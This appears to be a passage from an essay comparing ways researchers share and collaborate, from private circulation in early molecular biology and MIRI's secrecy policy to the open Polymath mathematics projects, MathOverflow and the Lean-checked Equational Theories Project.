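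Crick's adaptor hypothesis was right, but the biochemists who proved it, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, had not heard of it. Michael Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, traces how they discovered the adaptors and their enzymes around the time Crick proposed the hypothesis, with no theory to guide them. Crick did not know of their experiments either. Fry concludes that the hypothesis had only a marginal effect on working scientists, while the experiments had an immediate and lasting one.

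The club's privacy can only be part of the reason. Fry reports that most researchers of the time ignored or distrusted the hypothesis, and those who distrusted it must have heard of it. Their caution was reasonable, because theoretical predictions about complex biological systems had usually been wrong. Hoagland and Zamecnik also succeeded without Crick's help, and it isn't clear that they would have been much faster with it.

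Still, people outside the club could read Gamow's mistaken model in the journals but not Crick's criticism of it. Some outsiders could also have used the club's ideas. Marshall Nirenberg, who began to decipher the genetic code in 1961, wasn't a member.

### The Information Exchange Groups

Also in 1961, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a much larger experiment in private circulation, which *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) reconstructs. Errett Albritton, an NIH administrator, set up Information Exchange Groups for researchers working on the same narrow topic. A member could send in an article, a comment or anything else, and the NIH would copy it and mail it to the whole group. Anyone above the level of graduate student could apply to join, but the group's chair had the final say.

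Albritton invited Crick, who had spent years sending informal papers to the RNA Tie Club. Crick refused, complaining that the field already had too much careless and rapid communication and that the idea of adding to it "fills me with horror". Others were keener, and the first group grew from 32 members to 386 in four years. By the end of 1965, the groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos, about 0.7 per member. Crick eventually changed his mind and sent one group an important paper on how adaptors recognise the genetic code.

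The groups ended because their members still needed journals. In September 1966, editors from 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to reject any article that had already circulated as a memo. Few researchers would give up a journal publication for a memo, and within two months the NIH announced it would close the groups. Cobb blames publishers and learned societies that were protecting their income and status. But the groups were also expensive. The NIH expected to spend $400,000 on them in 1967, over $3 million in today's money.

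In surveys, 94 percent of responding members said that a memo had improved a research decision. Yet Cobb finds no evidence that the groups increased debate, which was one of Albritton's main aims. About 80 percent of the memos were articles, and a third of those had already been accepted by a journal. The groups gave members faster access to work, but most of it was nearly finished, so there was less reason to discuss what the author should change.

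### Discussion in private documents

Private drafts in AI safety seem to attract more discussion than public posts. Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI safety on public forums for many years, noticed that drafts in shared online documents often received about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never commented publicly. Dai thought this was wasteful because many of the arguments never reached the final article, and he publicly asked why people preferred to discuss drafts privately.

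This was one person's impression, not a count. Some of the comments only corrected typos, and the drafts people showed Dai may have been unusually interesting. But the researchers who replied mostly accepted the observation and tried to explain it.

One author who preferred private drafts gave three reasons. Authors usually know who their best critics are, so asking the public for comments would lower the average quality of the replies. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, whereas nobody has to answer every comment on a public post. And authors can correct embarrassing mistakes in a private draft before they become part of a permanent record.

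Commenters have similar reasons. One said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often stopped them from writing it. In a document shared with people who knew them well, they could say roughly what they meant without worrying that a stranger would take it as a confident prediction. A member of the LessWrong team added that critics in public sometimes attack a side remark, and the author must either spend time defending it or appear to have no answer. People who represent an organisation have to be even more careful.

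Some advantages of shared documents do not depend on privacy, so a public forum could offer them too. For example, a comment appears next to the sentence it is about, and the author can revise the text as the discussion goes on.

Dai worried that a poor comment on a private draft would mean no more invitations, and enjoyed commenting in public more. The worry had some basis, since Dai had seen two important drafts only after learning of them by accident and asking for access. Another participant had felt the same, though not strongly or often. The LessWrong team member had assumed that people felt safer in private, but now thought this might be more true of authors than of the people they invite.

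Exclusion matters more in a field without a paradigm. Where there are rival schools, an author who chooses trusted colleagues as critics may choose only people who share their assumptions, and the discussion can be friendly and detailed but wrong about the foundations. The author who defended private drafts recognised this danger, and wanted disagreements that the chosen critics had missed to come out after publication. The danger is smaller where everyone has had similar training, because an author's five chosen critics will probably notice the same mistakes as anyone else.

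That division of labour works only if authors publish their drafts. Dai pointed out that many drafts appear much later or never. Defenders of private drafts suggested that commenters could post their best arguments publicly, and that established researchers could watch public forums for newcomers worth inviting. The LessWrong team member replied that people generally do neither, because the incentives discourage it. In Heesen's terms, a good comment on someone else's draft is a partial result that earns almost no credit outside the document.

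### Secrecy for the sake of safety

In 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

One reason was that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI thought its work could turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, and that it might take years to find out which. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make calculations faster. Discoveries of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning, although nobody could have used it alone to recognise a cat in a photograph.

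The institute also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas when they didn't yet know whether the consequences might be dangerous. They reported brainstorming more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. These impressions come from people who had chosen the policy, but are similar to what Dai's respondents said about private documents.

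Finally, MIRI expected outsiders to gain little from its early work. Soares compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed their hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, and would have had less to work from if Faraday had kept the notebooks private.

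MIRI expected to find it harder to recruit researchers, attract donors and get useful criticism, and it gave up some chances to help people elsewhere working on the same problems. It judged that its research would still go faster overall.

Readers were divided over the policy when Rob Bensinger shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). One commenter thought the policy very bad for building a field but sensible for an institute that only wanted to make research progress. Another pointed out that future researchers learn by reading current work, and that even rough notes would help the most dedicated of them. A student planning a dissertation on related questions understood the reasons for the policy but didn't want to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. A fourth commenter recommended having several independent teams, since they would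 be unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw. Secrecy doesn't prevent having independent teams, and may even keep their ideas more diverse, but the teams can't find flaws in each other's work until they compare it.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute was prioritizing policy and public communication, and said that neither it nor the rest of the field had made much progress on alignment compared with what was needed.

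MIRI's failure is weak evidence that secrecy was a mistake. It was trying to develop new foundations for AI without the usual methods of machine learning, which is very difficult, and it would probably have failed in public too. No one can compare its private research with its published work either, such as Kosoy and Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism, because MIRI said that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

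Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful to others. In Zollman's model, a disappointing trial is still evidence for everyone who sees it. Outsiders knew MIRI's general aims and that its leaders had lost hope, but not the technical details of what it had tried. A researcher with a similar idea therefore could not tell whether MIRI had already ruled it out. A critic from another school who had seen the details might have been able to tell Soares which of his three explanations was right.

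## The Polymath projects: open collaboration on one fixed problem

On 27 January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a research problem together in public. He wanted to test a prediction by Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, that the internet would make much larger scientific collaborations possible. Anyone could join, and participants would post ideas as they had them, including half-formed ones, which is almost the opposite of the policy MIRI later chose. Five days later Gowers posted the problem for what became Polymath1. The Polymath wiki lists fifteen more numbered projects, proposed or started between 2009 and 2018.

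The projects tested open collaboration under favourable conditions, because mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is correct. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field may disagree even about what would count as a solution. The participants also worked mostly in writing on public blogs, so other researchers could study how they did it.

### Polymath1

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. On a three-by-three board, each cell has a two-digit label giving its row and column, so 23 is the cell in row 2 and column 3. A line is the three cells you get by replacing one or both digits of a label with x and then setting x to 1, 2 and 3 in turn. For example, 1x gives the top row (11, 12, 13) and xx gives a diagonal (11, 22, 33). The other diagonal doesn't count as a line. You can mark six of the nine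 cells without completing a line, but not seven.

A board with n dimensions has 3ⁿ cells, each with a label of n digits, and the rule for lines is the same. The largest number of cells you can mark without completing a line is called cₙ. According to the theorem, cₙ/3ⁿ approaches zero as n grows. The same holds for boards with more than three cells along each side.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave under a repeated transformation. Gowers wanted a more elementary, combinatorial proof. At first he asked only about boards with three cells to a side, and he would also have accepted an explanation of why his suggested approach was unlikely to work.

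*Massively Collaborative Mathematics* describes the rules Gowers set for taking part. Comments had to be short and express a single idea, and incomplete thoughts were especially welcome. Participants were not supposed to go away and do calculations on paper, because everyone was meant to see how the others were thinking. Gowers hoped to solve the problem "with no single individual having to think all that hard". He also suggested publishing any result under a shared pseudonym.

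In his *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, Nielsen reports that six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were four professors, a graduate student and a high-school teacher. Three days later Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used his own blog to start a second discussion about the values of cₙ for small n, while the search for a proof continued on Gowers's blog. Nielsen set up a wiki for background material and longer arguments.

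On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totaling 170,000 words. The proof covered boards of every size and used a different approach from the one Gowers had proposed. Another mathematician, Tim Austin, soon released a further proof. According to *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009), he cited Polymath1 as crucial to it.

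The blog software was not designed for any of this. Barany (2010), in *'[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, traces how the participants adapted it. Comments appeared in order of time, so separate lines of argument soon became tangled. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer back to them. Tao preferred a single long thread that someone could sort out later, but after much discussion and a poll, Gowers divided the work among several threads on the two blogs. Each new thread began at a fresh multiple of 100, which kept every number unique. Later, from the 800s on, people could also reply directly beneath a comment. (The software caused smaller problems too. When one participant typed the number 48 in brackets, part of it turned into a smiley.)

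The project received more than twenty comments a day, so someone also had to point out which ideas were promising. Gowers and Tao did most of this by commenting often on how the work was going. Barany notes that ideas had a better chance if their authors could explain them in a blog comment, and that the project favoured mathematicians who already read the right blogs. Barany had studied mathematics and knew of both Gowers and Tao, but he first heard about Polymath1 in July, four months after the announcement.

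### How many people did the work

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but ended up with a handful, "all of whom I knew personally". Other counts depend on who is included. At least 118 people posted in the Polymath1 discussions between February and July 2009, and 27 had written mathematical comments by the time of the announcement. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* names a core of six professional mathematicians who did most of the work.

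Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur, who study how people collaborate online, published the first data analysis of the project in *The Polymath Project* (2011). They found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something highly influential. They also concluded that leadership played an important role. *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011), an article in New Scientist, presented the study as evidence that a large group of amateurs and professionals can be as effective as brilliant loners. This gives the amateurs too much credit if six professionals did most of the work.

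Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, extended the analysis to five projects.

| Project | Aim | Posts | People posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | An elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem | 1,867 | 118 |
| Polymath4 | A fast method, without random choices, for finding large primes | 545 | 63 |
| Polymath5 | The Erdős discrepancy problem, about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1 | 2,586 | 107 |
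| Polymath8 | Smaller bounds on gaps between primes | 3,363 | 199 |
| Polymath15 | A better upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant | 1,021 | 57 |

In four of the projects, the most active 10 percent of people wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active 20 percent wrote that share. So in Polymath1, about 12 people averaged some 125 posts each, and the other 106 averaged between three and four. Very active people and occasional contributors each replied to others in their own group more often than expected by chance.

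Gargiulo and colleagues argue that occasional contributors still help. On days with twice as many people posting, there were about 2.75 times as many posts, and core members wrote more when more occasional contributors posted. But an exciting idea would draw posts from both groups, so the occasional contributors need not be the cause. More posts also don't necessarily mean more progress.

Their measure of originality is better evidence for the value of occasional contributors. A post scores highly if its mathematical terms differ from those in earlier posts but recur in later ones. The most active members wrote more than their share of such posts in Polymath1, Polymath4 and Polymath8, but in Polymath5 the least active groups did. The measure doesn't distinguish a good idea from a bad one that everybody discussed at length. Still, the results are consistent with Cranshaw and Kittur's finding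 that a person doesn't need to post often to be useful.

### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

In May 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. The twin prime conjecture is the same statement with a distance of 2, so a smaller number would be a step towards it. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest number his method could give, and other mathematicians began lowering it within weeks. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (2014), a retrospective by the participants in Polymath8, describes what happened.

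Zhang's argument uses sets of whole numbers such as 0, 2 and 6. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime, and adding 11 gives 11, 13 and 17. The set 0, 2, 4 can't keep producing three primes, because one of the shifted numbers is always divisible by 3. A set is called admissible if no prime rules it out in this way. Zhang showed that if an admissible set has k members, with k at least 3,500,000, there are infinitely many ways to shift it so that at least two members become prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the set. One could therefore lower the bound by finding a narrower set with k members or by showing that a smaller k is enough.

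| Bound | How mathematicians reached it |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko replaced one crude estimate, in a comment on the question site MathOverflow |
| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison improved Zhang's set with the help of a computer, in a blog post |
| 48,112,378 | Participants lowered k to 2,947,442 |
| About 390,000 | Participants improved a function in the argument, which lowered k to 34,429 |
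| About 280,000 | János Pintz improved the numerical constants, and participants corrected the arithmetic |
| 4,680 | Participants lowered k to 632, ending the project's first phase |
| 600 | James Maynard found a simpler and stronger method |
| 246 | Participants, now including Maynard, improved the new method |

By the middle of June, the participants had divided into five groups. Two groups improved different estimates of how evenly the primes are distributed. A third combined these into one estimate, a fourth turned it into a value of k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest admissible set of that size. Each group needed only the result from the group before it. The final paper had 163 pages, but nobody had to understand all of it during the research.

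A single number that anyone could lower helped coordinate this work. Participants could see at once whether an idea worked and which group was holding back the rest, so they didn't need to argue about it. Small efforts could also be rewarding. Tao had meant to return to a long project of his own, but ten minutes' work on the primes offered a chance to hold the world record, however briefly. People who couldn't understand the mathematics still tracked the number, and Gergely Harcos, another participant, found that for a couple of months colleagues asked about it before anything else.

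Some worried that such a prominent project would discourage other people from working on the problem. Tao points to the many papers that appeared at the same time as evidence that it didn't. Philippe Michel, who joined in June with improvements he and three colleagues had worked out, thinks they would probably never have made such technical work public without the project.

However, the most important advance after Zhang's came from outside the project. Maynard read some of the posts but avoided working too close to the project, so as not to compete with it. While revisiting ideas he'd had months earlier, he found a way to reach 600 without the hardest part of Zhang's argument, on which Polymath8 had spent much of its effort. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Working on a shared number encourages people to improve the current method, but doesn't show them when to look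 for another. Zollman's model gives a reason to keep a few researchers working apart from the group for this purpose, though one case can't show how often it helps.

### Joining a project late

Tao estimated that even Polymath8 had only "perhaps a dozen or two" active participants. After Polymath1, Gowers concluded that people could not make even a small contribution without understanding the big picture. He wondered whether this was true of every large mathematical collaboration or only of his own, because of how he had organised it.

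Understanding the project as a whole meant reading the 170,000-word discussion. That would take about twelve hours at the speed of ordinary prose, and mathematics takes much longer. Nielsen's *update on the polymath project*, written after the first week, compared this with the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of thousands of people on the internet. Newcomers could join that game late because only the current position mattered, and Irina Krush, one of the team's leading players, maintained a public analysis of the possible moves. Open-source programmers have a similar advantage, since they can work from the current code without knowing its history and choose a small, self-contained task from a public list of bugs.

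A larger group would also have had more to read. Nielsen guessed that Polymath1 was near the size at which people spend their time following the conversation instead of working on the problem, and that it had already passed that size for some people who wanted to help. Reading also piles up in other large communities, but the problem is worse in a joint proof because members can't safely skip most of the posts.

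Polymath8 solved part of this problem. Andrew Sutherland, who was not an expert in the relevant number theory, noticed that finding narrow admissible sets was almost a separate puzzle, ran a few computations and joined. Whenever a thread grew long, its host started a new one with a summary. Other parts of the project still required a lot of background, and Harcos found it hard to keep up with the posts.

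Newcomers also had to make their mistakes in front of a large audience. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor who took part, was surprised when many colleagues admired his bravery. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false, and didn't regret it. Maynard felt lucky not to have realised how many people were reading, since he might otherwise have held back unfinished ideas that proved useful. These mathematicians got used to the kind of exposure that led many alignment researchers to prefer private drafts, but the retrospective includes few of the people who were put off by it. One undergraduate who followed the project wrote that he had stayed quiet because he had nothing to contribute, and suspected that many other students had done the same.

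### From comments to a paper

The Polymath1 participants found a proof in six weeks, but writing it up took closer to six months. The argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, and one participant, Ryan O'Donnell, did most of the writing. The project's rules had spread the thinking among many people, but writing a paper requires someone to understand how all of it fits together.

Polymath8's participants shared the writing more evenly, and different people worked on different sections at once. This made it harder to be sure that the whole paper was correct. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on admissible sets, felt somewhat uncomfortable about being a "coauthor" of arguments he had not fully understood. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the paper line by line, recalculated every constant and found only one fairly minor mathematical mistake. The journal's referees then found a few more. Kowalski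 warned that a similar paper could have serious errors if its authors worked more independently and had no leader like Tao.

Participants signed their research papers "D.H.J. Polymath", after the initials of the density Hales-Jewett theorem. A shared name avoids arguments about who counts as an author when contributions range from a single remark to months of work. It also makes it harder for appointment committees to credit individuals. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, accepted that the time he spent might not count towards it, although he considered himself a coauthor of the second phase. Maynard, who had no permanent post, warned younger mathematicians of a similar risk, though he could take the risk himself because the project built on his own published result. The retrospective, however, appeared under its authors' real names at the journal's request.

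### The projects that stalled

Most of the sixteen projects did not reach their original goal. Polymath4 produced a published partial result but failed to beat the fastest known method for finding primes. Participants in Polymath2, which began in February 2009, were trying to restart it on the wiki sixteen months later. Several others started with as much energy as the successful projects but ran into obstacles nobody could overcome, and participation fell below what the Polymath8 retrospective calls "critical mass".

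Barany thought that later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether their organisers and contributors stayed involved. This is true almost by definition, since people tend to leave a project that has stopped making progress. Polymath5 suggests that projects often get stuck before people leave. It attracted 2,586 posts over nearly three years, many more than Polymath1, but did not solve the Erdős discrepancy problem.

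Because the discussions were public, researchers could use the work later. Tao used results from Polymath5 when he solved the discrepancy problem in 2015. Bartłomiej Siudeja, working outside the Polymath projects, used ideas from Polymath7 in a paper on that project's problem, a conjecture about where the hottest point of an insulated triangular plate ends up. Other researchers could see what the participants had tried and how far each attempt had got, which outsiders could not do with MIRI's private research.

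Inverse's *Dream Teams* reports that Kittur later called Polymath "a bit of a perfect storm" because it began when people happened to be experimenting with new ways to collaborate online. The projects' results suggest another reason few researchers have copied them, which is that many research problems don't suit the format.

### A claimed proof and some olympiad problems

In August 2010, the computer scientist Vinay Deolalikar released a paper that claimed to prove that P is not NP. Roughly, this would mean that computers can quickly check the solutions to some problems but cannot quickly find them. The claim looked plausible enough that experts took it seriously and examined it in public, mostly on the blog of the computer scientist Richard Lipton. They collected their findings on the Polymath wiki and soon agreed that the errors they had found probably could not be fixed. Martin and Pease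 (2013) report in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* that the paper was withdrawn after this rapid analysis.

Checking a proof is in some ways better suited to an open group than finding one. Everyone starts from the same text, specialists can check the parts they know, and a single reader can refute the proof by finding a fatal mistake. But the experts came because P versus NP is one of the most famous questions in their field. The episode shows how well open review can work when a paper gets much more attention than most papers do.

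Tao and others also ran four "mini-polymaths", in which volunteers solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, always within 48 hours. The projects were still inefficient in one sense, since Martin and Pease found that only 24 percent of the 174 comments on the third one contributed to the final proof. A third of the comments gave examples, and the rest included conjectures and friendly remarks.

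The mini-polymaths had a similar format to the research projects and some of the same participants, but they worked on olympiad problems, which are hard but certain to have a solution. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (2016), Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the two and found that a few people dominated the research discussions more than the olympiad ones. Research comments came more slowly overall, but the quickest research exchanges were faster than the quickest olympiad ones. Research comments were also more polite and closer in wording to the original problem statement. A program could tell the two kinds apart with about 90 percent accuracy, even without words about the topic.

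They also tested whether a breakthrough can be recognised from the discussion. Programs and graduate students in applied mathematics tried to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best programs did better than chance and about as well as the students. The comment itself was a better guide than the discussion before it or the replies after it, so ranking comments by the reactions they get might miss some of the important ones. Kloumann and colleagues caution that the rules encouraged people to post quickly, and that researchers who normally think alone for long periods may have behaved unnaturally.

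### What success depended on

Sutherland thought Polymath8 had worked because the problem was famous enough to attract people, progress was easy to measure, the work divided into nearly independent parts, and the leader understood the project as a whole. He did not claim that every project needs all four conditions, and the other projects show that some matter more than others.

Having a famous problem helped Polymath8 recruit participants, but Polymath5 did not solve its problem, which was also well known. A measure of progress was useful to Polymath8 even when the bound it was trying to lower was not improving. In the project's second phase, participants tried to improve a bound of 12 that depends on an unproved conjecture. To do this they needed a quantity called M₄ to exceed 2, and they spent weeks raising it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951. A new trick brought it to 2.018, and the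 bound fell to 8, though under a stronger conjecture. Polymath1 succeeded without such a measure, with Gowers and Tao judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

Dividing the work let more people help with Polymath8, as Sutherland's case shows. Polymath1's work was harder to divide neatly, and the project depended more on its small core of participants. Both projects had leaders who wrote summaries and understood most of the argument. Kowalski's experience of checking the Polymath8 paper suggests that such leaders were necessary for correctness as well as morale. The projects also had participants like Harcos and Maynard who were willing to be wrong in public.

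The difficulty of the problem probably mattered most. Polymath1 looked for a new proof of a theorem already known to be true, and Polymath8 improved a proof that Zhang had just found. The olympiad problems had known solutions. Polymath5 and Polymath7 took on open conjectures for which the existing methods may not have been strong enough. According to *CrowdMath* (2026), the organisers of CrowdMath, a programme for students that Polymath inspired, consider difficulty when choosing problems, and each year since 2016 they have picked a few unsolved ones that are at research level but approachable. An open problem can also turn out to be easier than it looks. In five days, the participants in Polymath14 answered an open question about ways of measuring length in algebraic structures called groups.

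## Question sites, reference works and machine-checked projects in mathematics

Most people who wanted to help with a Polymath project had to follow a long argument first. Mathematicians also divide work online in ways that require less from each contributor. On MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site, someone posts a question small enough for a few strangers to answer in a day or two. The Stacks Project and the nLab, two online reference works, set out definitions and results for others to look up and build on. In the Equational Theories Project, volunteers submitted proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

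Each of these methods suits only some problems. A MathOverflow question needs an answer that other experts will recognise. A reference work needs definitions stable enough to be worth writing up, and Lean can't check a proof until someone has stated the theorem with complete precision.

### MathOverflow

MathOverflow opened in September 2009. Under its rules, questions should be clear and precise and have definite answers. Moderators close questions that don't fit, and some users complain that this restricts discussion. Readers vote answers up or down, and each author's votes add up to a public reputation score. Tausczik and Pennebaker, in *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community*, compared a survey of users with their behaviour on the site and concluded that building a reputation was an important reason to contribute.

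In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) classified 100 MathOverflow questions about group theory, the study of symmetry, to see what people use the site for.

| What the question asked for | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | 36 |
| What is known about an object or phenomenon | 28 |
| An example | 14 |
| A formula or a way to compute something | 5 |
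| A different proof of a known result | 5 |
| A reference | 4 |
| Help with a confusion, such as two sources that disagree | 3 |
| Motivation or background | 3 |
| Other, such as duplicates that moderators closed | 2 |

Seventy-eight of the questions got a reasonable answer and another 12 got a partial or helpful one. Most answers were easy for other users to check, because they were facts the writer already knew or short inferences from them. Answers cited published work in 56 percent of cases and gave specific examples in 34 percent. The tone was informal, and in 37 percent of the discussions someone acknowledged and corrected a mistake.

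Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, in *Collaborative Problem Solving*, studied how people build on one another's answers. They took 150 research-level questions from across the site, left out simple requests for references, and sorted 737 contributions into five types. They then looked at how the best answer's score changed in the hours after each type of contribution.

| Contribution | Questions that received it | Change in the best answer's score |
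|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 91.3% | +0.35 in the same hour |
| Revising an answer | 42.7% | +0.51 in the same hour |
| Extending an answer | 22.0% | +0.43 in the same hour |
| Critiquing an answer | 45.3% | +0.08 in the third hour |
| Clarifying the question | 38.0% | −0.08 in each of the first two hours, +0.16 in the third |

These figures are for a contribution with the highest possible rating for its type, and the average contribution's rating was less than half that. The differences are still fairly large, given that the best answer's score rose by only 0.06 in an average hour. Improving someone else's answer seems to be worth about as much as providing new information. A clarification can make the existing answers look worse before it leads to better ones.

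The five types together explained only 3.3 percent of the variation in scores, and scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Martin and Pease cite earlier research by Tausczik and Pennebaker, which found that answers scored higher if the writer had published more papers or had a higher reputation on the site. Better mathematicians may write better answers, but voters may also favour names they know.

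One of the 150 discussions shows how a clarification can help. A user asked whether the theory of categories is decidable (roughly, whether a computer program could settle every statement about a very general kind of mathematical structure). Nobody was sure exactly what the question meant. Joel David Hamkins, a professor, answered two different interpretations. François Dorais, another professor, then wrote down a precise version, and after some argument the two posted equivalent solutions at about the same time. Their solutions left open the specific case the user had asked about. Bjorn Poonen, who knew that area better, settled it the next day by building on their work.

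Much of the work in a preparadigmatic field is also finding the right question. But Hamkins and Dorais had the same training in logic, which helped them recognise a precise version of the question. Martin and Pease saw few attempts to form new concepts in their sample and little serious disagreement, which they attribute partly to the site's rules and partly to its users' shared background. Discussions are also short, and over 80 percent of the activity happens in the first two days. A site with the same rules would probably exclude the questions that matter most to a field without a paradigm, such as what its central terms should mean.

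MathOverflow's answers reach the research literature. Tausczik and colleagues counted 66 articles and preprints that acknowledged help from the site. Tausczik's separate citation analysis, *Citation and Attribution in Open Science*, found that some mathematicians treated posts as a legitimate scholarly source, though there were some problems with references and attribution.

### The Stacks Project and the nLab

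An answer on MathOverflow appears under the question that prompted it, and the next person who needs it may not look there. Reference works arrange results by subject instead.

The Stacks Project is a free online textbook of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. It has more than 7,000 pages and includes proofs of nearly all the results it uses. Readers can comment on any result or send in corrections and new material, but Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, reviews the changes and decides which ones to include.

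Each definition, lemma and theorem has a permanent tag, a four-character code of letters and digits, that still leads to it if it moves. A result that is no longer needed can go into a chapter of obsolete material, so that old citations still work. In an ordinary textbook, Lemma 12.4 may become Lemma 13.1 in the next edition, and anyone who follows an old citation finds the wrong result. With tags, an author who needs one technical lemma can cite exactly that lemma instead of proving it again or making readers search a long book.

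The nLab began in 2008 as a companion to a group blog about category theory. It is a wiki, so anyone can edit a page without asking first. Contributors use it partly as a shared notebook and discuss changes on a separate forum. A page may be unfinished or contain original research, and it doesn't have to be neutral about which approach is best. The nLab keeps every past version of a page, so an author can cite a numbered version. But a reader who follows that citation won't see later corrections, and the current page may no longer contain the passage the author meant.

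The Stacks Project is therefore better for citing a result, and the nLab is probably better for learning how an unsettled subject fits together. Higher category theory, one of the nLab's main subjects, had at least ten competing definitions of its basic object in the early 2000s. A wiki page can list rival definitions and explain how they are related, but a textbook has to choose one when thousands of later results depend on each early definition. De Jong could choose because algebraic geometers had settled most of their definitions decades earlier, so the Stacks Project's success doesn't show that permanent tags would help a field whose definitions change every year.

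### The Equational Theories Project

In *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean*, Tao (September 2024) suggested that volunteers map how thousands of simple algebraic laws depend on one another, with Lean checking every contribution. Tao, who had helped lead the Polymath projects, attributed the rarity of large collaborations in mathematics to high barriers to entry, the demand for complete rigour, and ways of working that don't scale (Tao, 2025). *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the resulting project tried to get around these obstacles.

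The laws concern an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements of a set into one, as addition does with numbers. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a magma. A law is an equation that holds for all its elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of distinct laws, the project's participants asked whether each magma that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second. This makes 22,028,942 questions (4,694 × 4,693).

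One counterexample is enough to show that one law doesn't imply another. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. In rock, paper, scissors, let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y, or x if they are the same. The commutative law holds because it doesn't matter which player is named first. The associative law fails because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

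Participants searched all the magmas with two to four elements by computer, and just 524 of these settled 13,632,566 of the questions, or 96 percent of those where the answer is no. They used automated theorem provers for many of the others. They could also combine results, since if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. With shortcuts like this, 10,657 proofs of implications and 586,925 refutations were enough to settle every question. Perhaps two dozen of the refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025.

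More than fifty people took part. They discussed ideas in an online chat and chose tasks from a list that the organisers kept on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Software prevented two people from claiming the same task. When a contributor submitted a proof, the software ran it through Lean and other checks, and a maintainer then reviewed it before adding it to the project.

Unlike in Polymath1, newcomers did not have to read everything others had done. Someone could apply one technique to a few laws and ignore the rest. An idea that failed on a hard case often worked on easier ones, so partial success was useful. Anyone could see how many questions remained. One late arrival introduced a theory that the first participants had not known about, and it became one of the project's methods. Bolan and colleagues also credit the fact that the problems required little background knowledge, unlike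 most research problems.

The speed may have kept the participants from developing some ideas. While studying one difficult law, they developed some sophisticated theory, then found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary for their purpose. They would not have developed the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. Bolan and colleagues suspect that automated provers may have settled other questions before anyone could find a more interesting argument.

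Other researchers are already using the results. *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning with equations, cites both the project and several later studies of the same problems. Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis have started a follow-up competition, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*.

### Accepting proofs from strangers

In a traditional collaboration, a few mathematicians who often know each other check one another's work and take joint responsibility for it. The Polymath projects relied on moderators to read and combine contributions. Moderators could not have done this for 22 million statements.

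Lean replaced most of this checking. It translates each proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. A maintainer doesn't need to know whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a computer program. The checks mattered because many of the participants' informal proofs contained significant errors.

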